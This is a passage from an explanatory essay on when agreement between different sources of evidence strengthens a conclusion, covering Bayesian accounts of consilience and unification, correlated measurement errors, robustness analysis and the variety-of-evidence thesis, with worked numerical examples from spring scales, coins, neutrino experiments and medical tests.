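Ptolemy's actual system adds to the bare version the condition that the line from the centre of Mars's epicycle to the planet always stays parallel to the line from the earth to the sun. This condition links the two periods as tightly as Copernicus's system does, so the evidence gives the strengthened Ptolemaic system the same boost. Myrvold answers that this system started from a lower probability, because it is a special case of the bare system and nobody had a reason to expect that special case before the measurements. Copernicus's system therefore still ends up more probable, unless it started out much less probable than the bare Ptolemaic one. Ptolemy believed it was much less probable, because he thought clouds and thrown objects would lag behind a turning earth.

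The philosopher Marc Lange raised a more general version of this objection in 2004. One hypothesis is that light comes in quanta. Another is that it doesn't but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it did. The two hypotheses make the phenomena equally informative about each other. Lange thought the phenomena supported the quantum hypothesis more, because it explained them by a common origin.

Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, replied with an example about coins. Two reports, each listing ten tosses, contain the same sequence of heads and tails. They may both describe the same ten tosses of one fair coin, or each may describe ten tosses of a different fair coin. The matching reports favour one coin over two by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. Someone who had given the one-coin hypothesis a probability of 1%, and the two-coin hypothesis 99%, should now give the one-coin hypothesis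 about 91%.

A third hypothesis is that there were two coins whose results happened to match. It also lets us predict each report exactly from the other, so its probability grows by the same factor as that of the one-coin hypothesis. But two fair coins match on all ten tosses only once in 1,024 cases, so its prior was 1,024 times lower than that of the plain two-coin hypothesis. The increase makes it only as probable as the plain two-coin hypothesis. Myrvold thinks Lange was right to find the coincidence less credible than the one-coin hypothesis, but wrong to think the evidence supported it less.

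A common cause isn't always the better explanation for two observations, because it may be less probable than two separate causes occurring together. Suppose a patient has two symptoms, which could come from one disease or from two diseases that cause one symptom each, and the symptoms are equally probable either way. If each of the two separate diseases affects 1 person in 100, independently, then 1 person in 10,000 has both. A single disease affecting 1 person in 1,000 would be the better explanation, but one affecting 1 in a million would not.

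Some philosophers would still give explanatory theories a higher prior probability. Myrvold thinks this is too sweeping as a general rule, since an explanatory theory can be implausible for other reasons, as Ptolemy thought the idea of a moving earth was. His only alternative is to give little credence to things one considers improbable, advice he admits is "utterly empty". His argument about updating seems right to me, but it shifts much of the dispute to the choice of priors, which the mathematics does little to settle.

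In *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid accept Myrvold's result for the kinds of observation that a theory could predict or rule out, but they argue that Bayesians can count other evidence as well. If scientists had good reason to doubt that any unified theory could fit two bodies of data, finding one is a surprising observation that can raise their confidence in it. The surprise has to be well founded, because otherwise conspiracy theories, which trace all sorts of events to one hidden origin, would benefit too. Scientists know only the theories they have thought of, so it is hard for them to judge how many unified theories were possible. The support from agreeing measurements does not depend on that judgement, because one estimate already makes the other more predictable.

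### Can likelihoods register a failure of consilience?

Helgeson and Myrvold both assume that likelihoods can represent what agreement adds. Forster (2006) denies this in *Counterexamples to a Likelihood Theory of Evidence*. He claims that the full data can sometimes show which of two hypotheses is true when the likelihoods alone cannot, and that consilience is a form of reasoning that likelihoods do not represent.

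In his example, the true law, hypothesis A, is Y = X + U, where U is an error of +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. In 20 independent trials, X is always 4, while Y is 3.5 in ten trials and 4.5 in the other ten. Hypothesis B reverses the relation to X = Y + V, where V is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability whatever the value of Y. A gives the observed Y values a probability of (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million, given the X values, and B gives the observed X values the same probability given the Y values.

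B nevertheless has an obvious defect. V is always +0.5 in the ten trials where Y is 3.5, and always −0.5 in the ten where Y is 4.5. Under B, the probability that V is positive must be 1/2 in both groups, but the first group gives an estimate of 1 and the second an estimate of 0, the largest disagreement possible.

Zhang and Zhang (2015), in *Likelihood and Consilience*, reply that A and B are not yet comparable, because the law of likelihood applies only to hypotheses about the same variables. A gives probabilities for Y and takes X as given, while B does the reverse. Forster had anticipated this objection and completed each hypothesis by adding that every observed value of its given variable had been certain to occur. The completed hypotheses cover both variables and still have equal likelihoods of (1/2)²⁰, but Forster argued that the data show that the completed B is false, because it still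 requires V to be unrelated to Y.

Zhang and Zhang object that the data are very improbable on B but not impossible, and that an improbable result counts against a hypothesis only if some rival made it more probable. The data favour A by 2²⁰ to 1 on how X depends on Y. But they favour B by the same factor on the Y values themselves, each of which was certain under the completed B and a matter of chance under A, so the two factors cancel. Zhang and Zhang compare this to drawing the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck. The draw favours a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds over an ordinary deck, but it doesn't make the trick deck believable.

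A more natural way to complete the hypotheses is to use the same probabilities in every trial. X is then 4 with certainty, and on hypothesis B, Y is 3.5 or 4.5 with a probability of 1/2 each. The likelihood of A stays at (1/2)²⁰, but that of B drops to (1/2)⁴⁰, because each trial now involves a random Y as well as a random V. As base-2 logarithms, the likelihoods are −20 and −40. Zhang and Zhang prove that

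log-likelihood of A − log-likelihood of B = n × [I(Y, V) − I(X, U)]

where n is the number of trials and I is the average mutual information per trial, calculated from the observed frequencies. Anyone who knows Y can work out V exactly, so I(Y, V) is one bit. X never varies and so carries no information about U, which makes I(X, U) zero. The difference is 20 × (1 − 0) = 20, so the failure of consilience accounts for the entire gap in the likelihoods.

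This refutes the claim that likelihoods must miss this kind of disagreement, but it doesn't break the tie between Forster's own completed hypotheses. Zhang and Zhang say we prefer A there because the completed B was already implausible before the trials. The arithmetic supports them, since someone writing down that version of B in advance would have had to choose one of 2²⁰ possible sequences of Y values. If we divide B's prior equally among those sequences, its average likelihood is (1/2)⁴⁰, the same as for the natural version. The completed B does well only because someone wrote the coincidence into it, as with the two coins that happened to match.

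The reply is also limited, as Zhang and Zhang acknowledge. Their equation covers one interpretation of consilience, in problems about the direction of cause and effect, and they leave open whether similar connections hold elsewhere. Hypothesis A also gets its perfect score without undergoing the test that B failed, because X was fixed at 4 throughout and the data could not have shown U varying with X.

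Some critics reject the law of likelihood itself, as the blog post *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) does. The post notes that the law's defenders generally limit it to simple hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to every result. Helgeson's two-mean hypothesis assigns such probabilities only after someone has chosen priors for the two means.

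## What makes two sources of data separate enough to count?

How strongly agreement between two sources supports a result depends on what the sources share, and having no observations in common is the weakest form of separation. The experimenter's five scale readings can be split into the first three, which average 2.007 kilograms, and the last two, which average 1.990. These two sets have no readings in common and agree to within their scatter, but the soft spring has made both averages about 0.10 kilograms too high.

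### What disjoint data sets can share

Two sources can share an error because they sample the same objects. Suppose two laboratories want the average mass of the coins that a mint produces, and both weigh the same bag of 50. If individual coins vary by 0.05 grams, the bag's average will typically differ from the mint's by about 0.007 grams, and both laboratories will share that error however good their scales are. Two tests of AI models have the same problem if they share some questions. Whether sharing objects matters depends on the quantity being measured, though. If the laboratories only want the average mass of the coins in that bag, they both have to use it, just as the spring and the push had to act on the same object.

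Two experiments can share equipment other than the detector. Maltoni and Schwetz give the example of two detectors that observe the same beam. If the beam is weaker than the physicists think, both detectors will count fewer particles than expected. Instruments with no parts in common can still share a calibration standard. If two manufacturers adjust their scales with the same one-kilogram weight, and that weight is really 0.999 kilograms, both scales will read 0.1% too high.

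Sources can also share a theoretical assumption. Solar neutrino experiments use several detection techniques, but physicists interpret all the results with the same predictions of how many neutrinos the sun emits. Or they may share a method of analysis. If two teams process separate data with the same program, and it discards unusually high readings but keeps unusually low ones, both results will be too low.

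Finally, an analyst may know the earlier result. If her own figure is far from it, she looks for mistakes, and if it is close, she stops looking. Suppose this habit moves her published figure 30% of the way from what she would otherwise have found to the earlier value. The gap between the two published figures then shrinks by 30%, which makes them seem to agree better, and a reader who averages them unknowingly gives the earlier experiment 65% of the weight. To prevent this, physicists sometimes hide the result from themselves until they have settled the analysis.

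### What partial dependence costs

Most real sources share some of their errors and not others. To see what that costs, take n estimates of a mass m and write each as m plus an error. Let every error have variance s², and let every pair of errors have correlation r, so that their covariance is rs². The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances (counting each pair in both orders), so the sum of the errors has variance

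ns² + n(n − 1)rs²

The average is the sum divided by n, so we divide the variance by n² and get

variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Each error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance rs² and a private part with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging n estimates reduces the private variance to (1 − r)s²/n but leaves the shared variance at rs². If the errors are unrelated, r is zero and the variance of the average is s²/n. The expected squared error of the scale readings, b² + σ²/n, has the same structure, with a first term that more readings don't reduce.

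We can also ask how many fully independent estimates would do as well. Setting s²/k equal to the variance above and solving for k gives the *effective number* of estimates:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

For ten estimates with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 10 ÷ 3.7, or about 2.7. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so adding more such estimates can never make them worth more than about 3.3 independent ones.

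| Correlation between errors | 2 estimates | 10 estimates | 100 estimates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Errors in different instruments can easily have a correlation of 0.3. For example, ten scales might each have a typical error of 0.01 kilograms and be calibrated with the same reference weight. If the uncertainty in that weight contributes 0.0055 kilograms to each scale's error, it accounts for 30% of the variance. Treating the errors as independent would give a typical error of 0.0032 kilograms for the average of the ten readings, when the true figure is 0.0061.

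The ten results would not look suspicious, either. The shared part of the error moves them together, so the expected variance among them is s²(1 − r), or 70% of what it would be for independent scales. Correlated estimates agree more closely than independent ones but carry less information. A very small spread can suggest that something is shared, but only if the analyst knows s from another source. It could also mean that the error bars are too wide.

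In practice the correlations are rarely all equal. Suppose the ten estimates come from two instruments, five from each, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group and none between the groups. Each group is worth 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5 independent estimates, and the two together are worth 2.94. An eleventh estimate from one of the same instruments raises the total to 2.97. An equally precise estimate from a third, unrelated instrument raises it to 3.94, if the experimenter weights each group by its precision.

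### Giving the shared error a parameter

When physicists know that several measurements share an error, they can include it in the model. Maltoni and Schwetz describe how to do this for an error that multiplies every prediction by the same unknown factor, ξ (the Greek letter xi). The factor is 1 if there is no error. The analyst lets the fit adjust ξ but adds a penalty to chi-squared,

[(ξ − 1) ÷ σ]²

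where σ is how far she thinks ξ might typically stray from 1.

For the softened spring, the scale measures ξm instead of m, and ξ would be the same for any other scale with the same fault. The push measures m directly. Suppose the experimenter thinks the spring's label could be wrong by about 3%. Using the averages from before, she looks for the values of m and ξ that minimise

[(2.00 − ξm) ÷ 0.009]² + [(1.90 − m) ÷ 0.01]² + [(ξ − 1) ÷ 0.03]²

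The best fit has a mass of 1.903 kilograms and a ξ of 1.05, which is the correct size for the spring's error. The disagreement between the spring and the push, which added 56 to chi-squared when the model assumed a perfect spring, now adds about 2.9. Maltoni and Schwetz treat the penalty as one more data set, so there are three pieces of information and two parameters, which still leaves one degree of freedom. The p-value is about 0.09, so the results are compatible. Almost all of the 2.9 comes from the penalty, which suggests looking for a fault in the calibration.

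Adding a parameter for the bias doesn't help with the scale readings alone, but it helps here because the push determines the mass separately. Without such a measurement, the analyst can only include the full 3% in the uncertainty of her answer.

The same method works for two detectors in one beam, or for the solar neutrino experiments, if the model includes one extra parameter for each shared uncertainty. The remaining errors are then unrelated, so the compatibility test applies again. This fit is mathematically equivalent to including the correlations directly in the error calculation.

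The result depends on σ. If the experimenter had trusted the spring to 1%, the disagreement would have added about 18 to chi-squared, and she would have concluded that something else was wrong. If she had allowed for 30%, the fit could have absorbed almost any disagreement. She also had to suspect the spring, because otherwise she would have had no reason to include ξ.

### When nobody knows the correlation

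Published results often don't include information about how their errors relate to those of other experiments. Koch (2025), in *Hypothesis tests and model parameter estimation on data sets*, proposes cautious methods for such cases. To test a model with no adjustable parameters against several published data sets, the analyst calculates chi-squared for each set separately and keeps only the largest value. Koch proves that this is the smallest total chi-squared that any pattern of correlations between the sets could produce. The analyst then compares it with the values expected for the largest of several independent chi-squareds.

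Koch applies this to two sets of eight measurements from T2K, a neutrino experiment in Japan. One model of how neutrinos interact with atomic nuclei had a chi-squared of 19.6 for one set and 13.9 for the other. Adding them as if they were independent gives 33.5 on 16 degrees of freedom, a p-value of about 0.006. Using only the larger value, 19.6, gives 0.024, roughly twice the p-value of that set alone. The model still looks doubtful, but less so than when the two sets are treated as independent.

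Koch also tested both methods on simulated data, with correlations of up to 0.99 between two blocks of five variables. Simple addition exaggerated the significance of results beyond about one standard deviation, while the method based on the largest value was conservative throughout.

For estimating a parameter, Koch recommends inflating the variance enough to cover the worst possible correlation, up to a chosen confidence level. For a plain average of ten equally precise estimates, the worst case is r = 1, where the ten give no more information than one and the variance is ten times what it would be under independence. That is much too large if the true correlation is 0.1, so it's usually worth trying to find out what the sources share before assuming the worst case.

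The Particle Data Group, which compiles standard values in particle physics, inflates error bars by a different rule, based on how much the measurements disagree. As Koch points out, this rule assumes that the measurements are independent. It therefore doesn't protect against a shared error that makes them agree.

Neither approach can account for an error that the experimenters left out of their stated uncertainties. If a second scale has the same soft-spring fault as the first, the stated error of their average is only 0.009 kilograms even when we assume their errors are perfectly correlated, but the actual error is 0.10 kilograms.

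### What philosophers have meant by independence

Statistical formulas take the errors as given, but an experimenter often has to decide what to do next before anyone can estimate r. Philosophers have discussed this problem under the name *robustness*. They call a result robust when scientists can detect it in many different ways, but they disagree about what counts as "different."

The philosopher William Wimsatt wanted methods to have independent chances of failure, and in 1981 he used a simple calculation to show why. If each of three methods fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. But if a fault common to all three accounts for 3 percentage points of each method's 10% chance of failure, the chance that they all fail together is just over 3%, about thirty times higher.

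Others have defined independence in relation to a hypothesis. Elliott Sober wrote about this kind of evidence in *Independent Evidence about a Common Cause* (1989), and Fitelson (2001), in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, developed an account partly inspired by the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. For Fitelson, two results are independent regarding a hypothesis H if each supports H just as strongly whether or not we already know the other. A sufficient condition for this is that

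P(e₁ and e₂ | H) = P(e₁ | H) × P(e₂ | H)

and that the same equation holds if H is false. H is then said to "screen off" the results from each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach required the same two equations of a common cause, and also that the cause make each effect more probable.

When both equations hold, the two results' likelihood ratios multiply. If each result is five times as probable when H is true as when it is false, the two together are 25 times as probable. If the second result only repeats the first, the combined ratio stays at five.

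The condition about H being false is hard to satisfy. Let H be the claim that the object's mass is 2.00 kilograms. If H is false, the mass could be anything else, and a scale reading of 1.90 makes it more likely that the push test will also give about 1.90. So even two separate instruments fail the condition. For a measured quantity, the earlier condition that the errors be unrelated given the true mass makes more sense.

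Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks that a new source counts if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results could not. The favoured hypothesis should make the new result very likely, and the rival very unlikely. He thinks independence is the wrong criterion altogether, and the sources may be almost identical in every other way.

His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. Brown first suspected that the cause was peculiar to that pollen, which was unusually large and cylindrical, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then wondered whether a vital force in living matter was responsible, but powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, also moved. The eventual explanation was that the liquid's molecules, whose motion was invisible, were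 pushing the particles around.

The accounts differ on what the mineral dust added to the evidence from pollen. By Wimsatt's standard, the two experiments are far from independent. Both used water, similar lighting and the same way of suspending the particles, and a problem with any of these could have made both results misleading. The experiments also fall short of Fitelson's standard, because once someone has seen stone dust move, seeing pollen move gives little further support to the idea that the liquid is responsible. But on Schupbach's account, the dust gave Brown the evidence he needed, because it ruled out a vital force as the cause of the motion.

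Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after many experiments with pollen an observer assigns a probability of 0.4 to the moving-liquid explanation, 0.5 to a vital force and 0.1 to everything else. Stone dust is nearly certain to move if the liquid is responsible, nearly certain not to if a vital force is, and has a one-half probability of moving otherwise. Seeing the dust move then raises the probability of the liquid explanation to about 0.89 (0.4 ÷ 0.45). Seeing motion in one more species of pollen would have raised it only to about 0.42, because the vital force predicts that motion just as well. The gain depends on how plausible the rival explanation was and how well it fitted the earlier results.

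Helgeson's definition also depends on the rival explanations, but it requires a quantity to compare. Suppose Brown had measured how vigorously equal-sized particles moved in each experiment. If one rival explanation is that a vital force moves the pollen and something unrelated moves the dust, the two measurements are independent in Helgeson's sense. Their agreement counts against that explanation, but not against one in which the lighting is responsible for both results. Since Helgeson requires only one rival of the right kind, we can't tell from the independence of two measurements how many other explanations survive.

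Schupbach's account fits Brown's work best, and it explains why sources that share much can be useful. If Brown had changed the particles, the liquid and the lighting all at once and the motion had stopped, he would not have known which change was responsible. Comparing samples that differed in few ways also helped researchers studying bacteria. Early electron micrographs showed a bag-shaped structure called the mesosome, but it appeared or disappeared depending on how they prepared the sample, so they concluded that the preparation was creating it.

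Dependence between sources can still be harmful. In the invented example, 11% of the probability still belongs to "everything else", which includes explanations nobody has thought of. Changing one thing at a time rules out the rivals on the list but may fail to rule out an unlisted one. Sources that differ in many ways at once have a better chance of ruling it out if they still agree. So Schupbach's test is better for choosing the next experiment, while the independence of the errors matters more for deciding how far to trust the final estimate.

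### Checking the errors one by one

Both ideas lead to a practical procedure. List the ways the first estimate could be wrong, and for each one ask whether it would move the second estimate in the same direction. Here is part of such a list for the spring and the push, assuming that a weight hanging over a pulley supplies the force:

| Possible error | Mass from the spring | Mass from the push | Could comparing them expose it? |
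|---|---|---|---|
| The spring is 5% too soft | 5% too high | No effect | Yes |
| The object is damp | Too high | Too high by the same amount | No |
| Local gravity is 0.3% weaker than assumed | 0.3% too low | 0.3% too high | Yes, with precise enough data |
| The experimenter expects 2.00 kg and rechecks only surprising results | Closer to 2.00 | Closer to 2.00 | No |

The row for gravity shows why the direction of an error matters. Both methods assume the same value for gravity, so they share any error in it, but the error shifts their estimates in opposite directions. If gravity is weaker than assumed, the spring stretches less, which makes the object seem lighter. The hanging weight also pulls less, so the object accelerates less and seems heavier. The two estimates move apart by 0.6%, or about 0.011 kilograms. That difference is too small to detect with the errors given earlier, but more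 data would reveal it.

The list leaves out errors that affect only the push, such as friction. Friction would slow the object and make it seem too heavy, so it could make the push agree with the soft spring. But friction would have to reduce the acceleration by about 5% to do so, and nothing about the spring makes that amount likely.

The experimenter should next estimate the size of each error that moves both results the same way. If moisture typically adds an uncertainty of 0.005 kilograms, and each method has a total typical error of 0.01 kilograms, then moisture accounts for a quarter of each method's variance. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25, and the two estimates together are as informative as 1.6 independent ones. She could include moisture as a parameter in the model, with a penalty based on the 0.005, but drying the object and weighing it again would probably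 be easier. A third method would not reduce this error if she used it on the same damp object.

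## Can agreement between different sources be weaker evidence than it looks?

Most scientists would rather have two positive results from different methods than two from the same method. Philosophers call the general claim the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. John Earman called it a "truism of scientific methodology" in 1992, as Landes (2020) notes in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*. In 2002, Bovens and Hartmann described a simple model in which the thesis is sometimes false, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*.

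### A source that might be guessing

In the model, a source gives a yes or a no to the question of whether some hypothesis H is true. With probability r the source is reliable, and its answer is always right. Otherwise it is unreliable, and its answer is yes with probability a whether H is true or not. (The full model also includes a testable consequence of H, which makes no difference to the result below.)

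Suppose one source gives two yeses. If H is true, this happens when the source is reliable, or when it is unreliable and happens to give yes both times, so the probability is r + (1 − r)a². If H is false, only an unreliable source can give a yes, and the probability is (1 − r)a². The likelihood ratio in favour of H is therefore

one source: [r + (1 − r)a²] ÷ [(1 − r)a²]

Now suppose the two yeses come from two sources whose reliabilities are unrelated. Each gives a yes with probability r + (1 − r)a if H is true, and (1 − r)a if it is false. The ratios for the two sources multiply:

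two sources: {[r + (1 − r)a] ÷ [(1 − r)a]}²

To find when two sources are better, set the second expression greater than the first and multiply both sides by (1 − r)²a². This gives

[r + (1 − r)a]² > (1 − r)[r + (1 − r)a²]

After expanding the square, the term (1 − r)²a² appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing what remains by r leaves r + 2(1 − r)a > 1 − r, which we can rearrange as

1 − 2(1 − r)(1 − a) > 0

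With r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the left side is 0.6, so two sources are better. Two yeses from one source favour H by 7 to 1, while two yeses from separate sources favour it by 16 to 1. But with r = 0.2 and a = 0.2, the left side is −0.28, so one source is better. Two yeses from one source then favour H by 7.25 to 1, and two from separate sources favour it by only about 5.1 to 1. One source can be better only if r and a are both below one half.

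The reason is that asking a source the same question again also tests the source. An unreliable source with a = 0.2 would usually give at least one no, so two yeses suggest that it isn't guessing. Suppose H starts at 50% and a source has a 20% chance of being reliable. That chance rises to 38% after one yes and 76% after two. With two separate sources, each has given only one yes, and the chance that at least one of them is reliable is only 67%. When r is already high, there is less to learn about the source, so asking a second source adds more than asking the first one again.

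This effect grows quickly. With r and a both at 0.2, ten yeses from one source favour H by about 2.4 million to 1, while ten from different sources favour it by about 3,300 to 1. Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, find this counterintuitive, because a long run of identical results from one instrument should eventually look suspicious.

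### Faults that repeat

The reversal depends on the assumption that each result from an unreliable source is independent of the last, like a new coin toss. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, argues that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like this. For example, an economist might calculate a misleading correlation between unemployment and the length of benefits because some third factor drives both. Recalculating it from the same data will give the same misleading number.

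Claveau's other example is OPERA, an experiment in Italy that in 2011 appeared to show neutrinos travelling from CERN faster than light. Physicists suspected an unknown systematic error, so an identical rerun with the same result would not have reassured them. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same beam but a different detector, so it could reveal an error in OPERA's detector, which turned out to be the source.

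Claveau therefore changes one assumption. An unreliable source is now stuck: it gives yes every time, with probability a, or no every time. The result for two separate sources stays the same, but a second yes from one source adds nothing, because a source stuck on yes was certain to give it. The ratio stays at its value for a single answer,

[r + (1 − r)a] ÷ [(1 − r)a]

which is always above 1 and therefore always smaller than its own square. Two separate sources now win for every value of r and a.

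| Source of the two yeses | r = 0.2, a = 0.2 | r = 0.6, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One source that guesses afresh when unreliable | 7.25 | 7 |
| One source that is stuck when unreliable | 2.25 | 4 |
| Two separate sources | 5.1 | 16 |

Neither version describes the softened spring exactly. Its readings still depend on the mass, so someone who knew about the 5% error could correct for it, whereas an unreliable source's answers in these models carry no information. Claveau leaves miscalibrated instruments aside for this reason. But for deciding whether to weigh the object again, the spring is much closer to a stuck source than to a guessing one, because its error repeats at every weighing.

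### Partly shared faults

Claveau found that when two sources share only some of their faults, making them slightly more independent can reduce the support from their agreement, even if they are stuck sources. This happened only for some values of r and a, and always with sources that were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

Landes traces Claveau's exceptions to the formula Claveau used for partial independence. For some values, that formula gives negative probabilities, such as −0.03% for the chance that one source is reliable while the other reports yes regardless of the truth. Landes proposes a simpler formula that removes the exceptions. He admits that some of them involve no negative probabilities, and attributes these to the odd way Claveau's formula moves from full dependence to full independence. His criticism of that formula is fair, but faults in real instruments may not follow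 the simpler one.

Landes's version is equivalent to assuming that two sources are fully independent with some probability and otherwise always in the same state (both reliable, both stuck on yes, or both stuck on no). With r = 0.6, a = 0.5 and a 50% chance of full independence, the ratio is 6, much closer to the 4 for one source than to the 16 for two fully independent sources.

Extending this to more sources shows how agreement can become suspicious. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the sources are in the same state, and a 90% chance that they are independent:

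| Sources, all giving yes | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a shared state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 256 | 20.9 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 8.8 |

Ten unanimous sources are weaker evidence than two. If H is false, ten independent sources would all give yes about once in ten million cases, but a shared fault produces a unanimous yes in 2% of cases, so it accounts for nearly all the false agreement. If H is true, ten independent sources would all give yes only 11% of the time, because some would probably be stuck on no. As more sources are added, the likelihood ratio falls back towards 4, its value for a single source. An analyst who was 90% sure the sources were independent but treated this as certain would overstate the evidence from ten sources by a factor of more than 100,000.

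### Biased sources that still respond to the truth

Osimani and Landes think both earlier models oversimplify sources. In their model, a reliable source makes random errors, and a biased one answers yes too often, though its answers still depend partly on the truth. They have medical research in mind, where a company's sponsorship may bias a study towards finding that its drug works.

Suppose a research group has a 50% chance of being biased. If it is unbiased, its studies give positive results for 80% of working drugs and 5% of useless ones. If it is biased, they give positive results for all working drugs and half of useless ones. Two positive studies of a drug from this group favour the conclusion that it works by about 6.5 to 1. If the two studies instead come from different groups that independently have the same chance of bias, they favour that conclusion by about 10.7 to 1.

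One group can still beat two in this model, but only under a narrow condition. For each type of source, divide the rate of false positives by the rate of true positives. For the unbiased studies, this is 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or 0.0625. Separate groups are better whenever the figure is higher for biased studies than for unbiased ones, and this doesn't depend on how likely bias is. So if biased studies always approve a working drug, repetition wins only when they approve a useless one less than 6.25% of the time. (Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, give 21% for a similar example, but they get it by using 95% and 20% as the rates of true and false positives, which doesn't match the study they describe.)

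A "biased" study in that range would be better evidence than an unbiased one, since its positive results would be more trustworthy. The advantage of repetition is also tiny here. If biased studies give positive results for a useless drug 6% of the time, two positive results from one group give a ratio of about 269, and two from separate groups give about 268. Osimani and Landes say the thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

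### Different predictions, same laboratory

Sources can also test different predictions of the hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this kind of variety can weaken the support for the hypothesis, even when the sources are probably reliable.

To put one of their numerical examples in medical terms, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. The disease produces each of two chemical markers in about a third of patients, independently, and each marker appears in only 1% of people without it. A laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, there is a one-third chance that its tests always come out positive, and otherwise they always come out negative. A positive test for the first marker raises the probability of disease from 50% to 79%. The doctor can then order a second test in four ways:

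| Second test, also positive | Probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Same marker, same laboratory | 79% |
| Different marker, same laboratory | 67% |
| Same marker, different laboratory | 94% |
| Different marker, different laboratory | 93% |

Repeating the test in the same laboratory gives the doctor no new information, because the result will be the same. But a positive result for the second marker in that laboratory makes the disease *less* likely than it was after one test. Only about one in nine patients with the disease has both markers, while a laboratory stuck on positive would report both every time. The probability that the laboratory is stuck on positive rises from 8% at the start to 39% after the first test and 67% after the second. Bovens and Hartmann had already found that a second positive result could lower the probability of a hypothesis in this way.

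Changing laboratories helps a lot, whichever marker the doctor chooses. This example does not use Claveau's formula for partial independence, so Landes's criticism does not affect it. Claveau and Grenier also prove that using a different marker and a different laboratory is always better than repeating the same test in the same laboratory. With two fully separate predictions, the reversal can happen only if the marker is better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting the disease, but many good medical tests meet this condition.

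Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. They calculate that changing the marker within one laboratory leads to a reversal in 28% of the range of possible parameter values. Nobody knows how often real cases fall in that part of the range, so 28% is not the probability of a reversal. In practice, varying the evidence helps most when it removes the fault most likely to have produced the first result, and changing the marker does not remove a fault in the laboratory.

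### Evidence that conflicts or cannot be compared

All these models start with two sources that both support the hypothesis. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) that scientists often don't have such agreement. When they study a question by several methods, some results may support the hypothesis while others count against it, and the results may be hard to compare at all. Stegenga discusses the dispute over how influenza spreads, in which different kinds of evidence supported different routes of transmission. An animal experiment and an outbreak study don't estimate a common number, so there is no obvious way to say how far they agree or how much weight each deserves.

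Selective reporting makes this worse. Suppose each source has r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, so each yes multiplies the odds on H by 4 and each no divides them by 4. If two independent sources give yes and a third gives no, together they multiply the odds by 4. A review that leaves out the third source because its method seems less relevant would report a factor of 16, and someone who reads only the review would see two different methods in agreement.

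Stegenga's point about conflict limits how often scientists can appeal to agreement, but agreement still has value when it occurs. It has value because the methods could have disagreed, and two methods that could never disagree would not test each other. The problem of comparison is less serious when the methods measure a single quantity, as with the spring and the push.

In 2017 Stegenga and Tarun Menon gave a more precise account of when agreement should count, separating two meanings of independent evidence. Methods can be independent because they use different materials, assumptions or theories, or their results can be independent in the probabilistic sense. The first kind doesn't guarantee the second, and without the second, several lines of evidence can support a hypothesis less than one of them would alone. This can happen with the two markers, because the tests look for different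 chemicals but both results depend on one laboratory. Stegenga and Menon also replied to Stegenga's earlier doubts by stating what a scientist would have to establish for an argument from agreement to work.

### Relying on the best procedure

Robert Hudson argues in *Seeing Things* (2014) that scientists mostly don't rely on agreement between independent procedures, even when philosophers say they do. Instead, they identify the most reliable procedure and trust its results. One of his cases is the mesosome, a spurious structure that several preparation methods had shown in early micrographs of bacteria. On Hudson's reading, microbiologists rejected it because they came to trust the methods that disturbed the cell least, not because they counted how many methods showed it and how many didn't. He makes a similar argument about Jean Perrin's evidence for atoms.

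The model partly supports this. With a = 0.5, one yes from a source that is 95% likely to be reliable gives a ratio of 39, while one from a source that is only 10% likely to be reliable gives about 1.2. It would take 19 independent sources of the weaker kind, all agreeing, to match the stronger one. With a modest chance of a shared fault, they would fall well short. A laboratory with a limited budget may therefore do better to improve its best instrument than to buy several poor ones.

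But a second source that was also 95% likely to be reliable would raise the ratio from 39 to 1,521, so a good procedure doesn't make agreement redundant. The 95% figure must also be justified. Scientists can sometimes do this from their understanding of how an instrument works, as Hudson emphasises, but the experimenter with the softened spring understood how a spring scale works. Her best reason to doubt the label on the spring was that the push gave a different mass.

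Hudson does accept using a second procedure to settle a specific doubt about the first, a practice he calls "targeted testing". He doesn't regard this as an argument from independent agreement, but Schupbach would, because the second procedure rules out a rival explanation. They therefore disagree partly about what to call the practice. The rest of their disagreement is about faults that nobody has suspected, which a targeted test can find only by luck.

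## Did agreement on Avogadro's number show that atoms exist?

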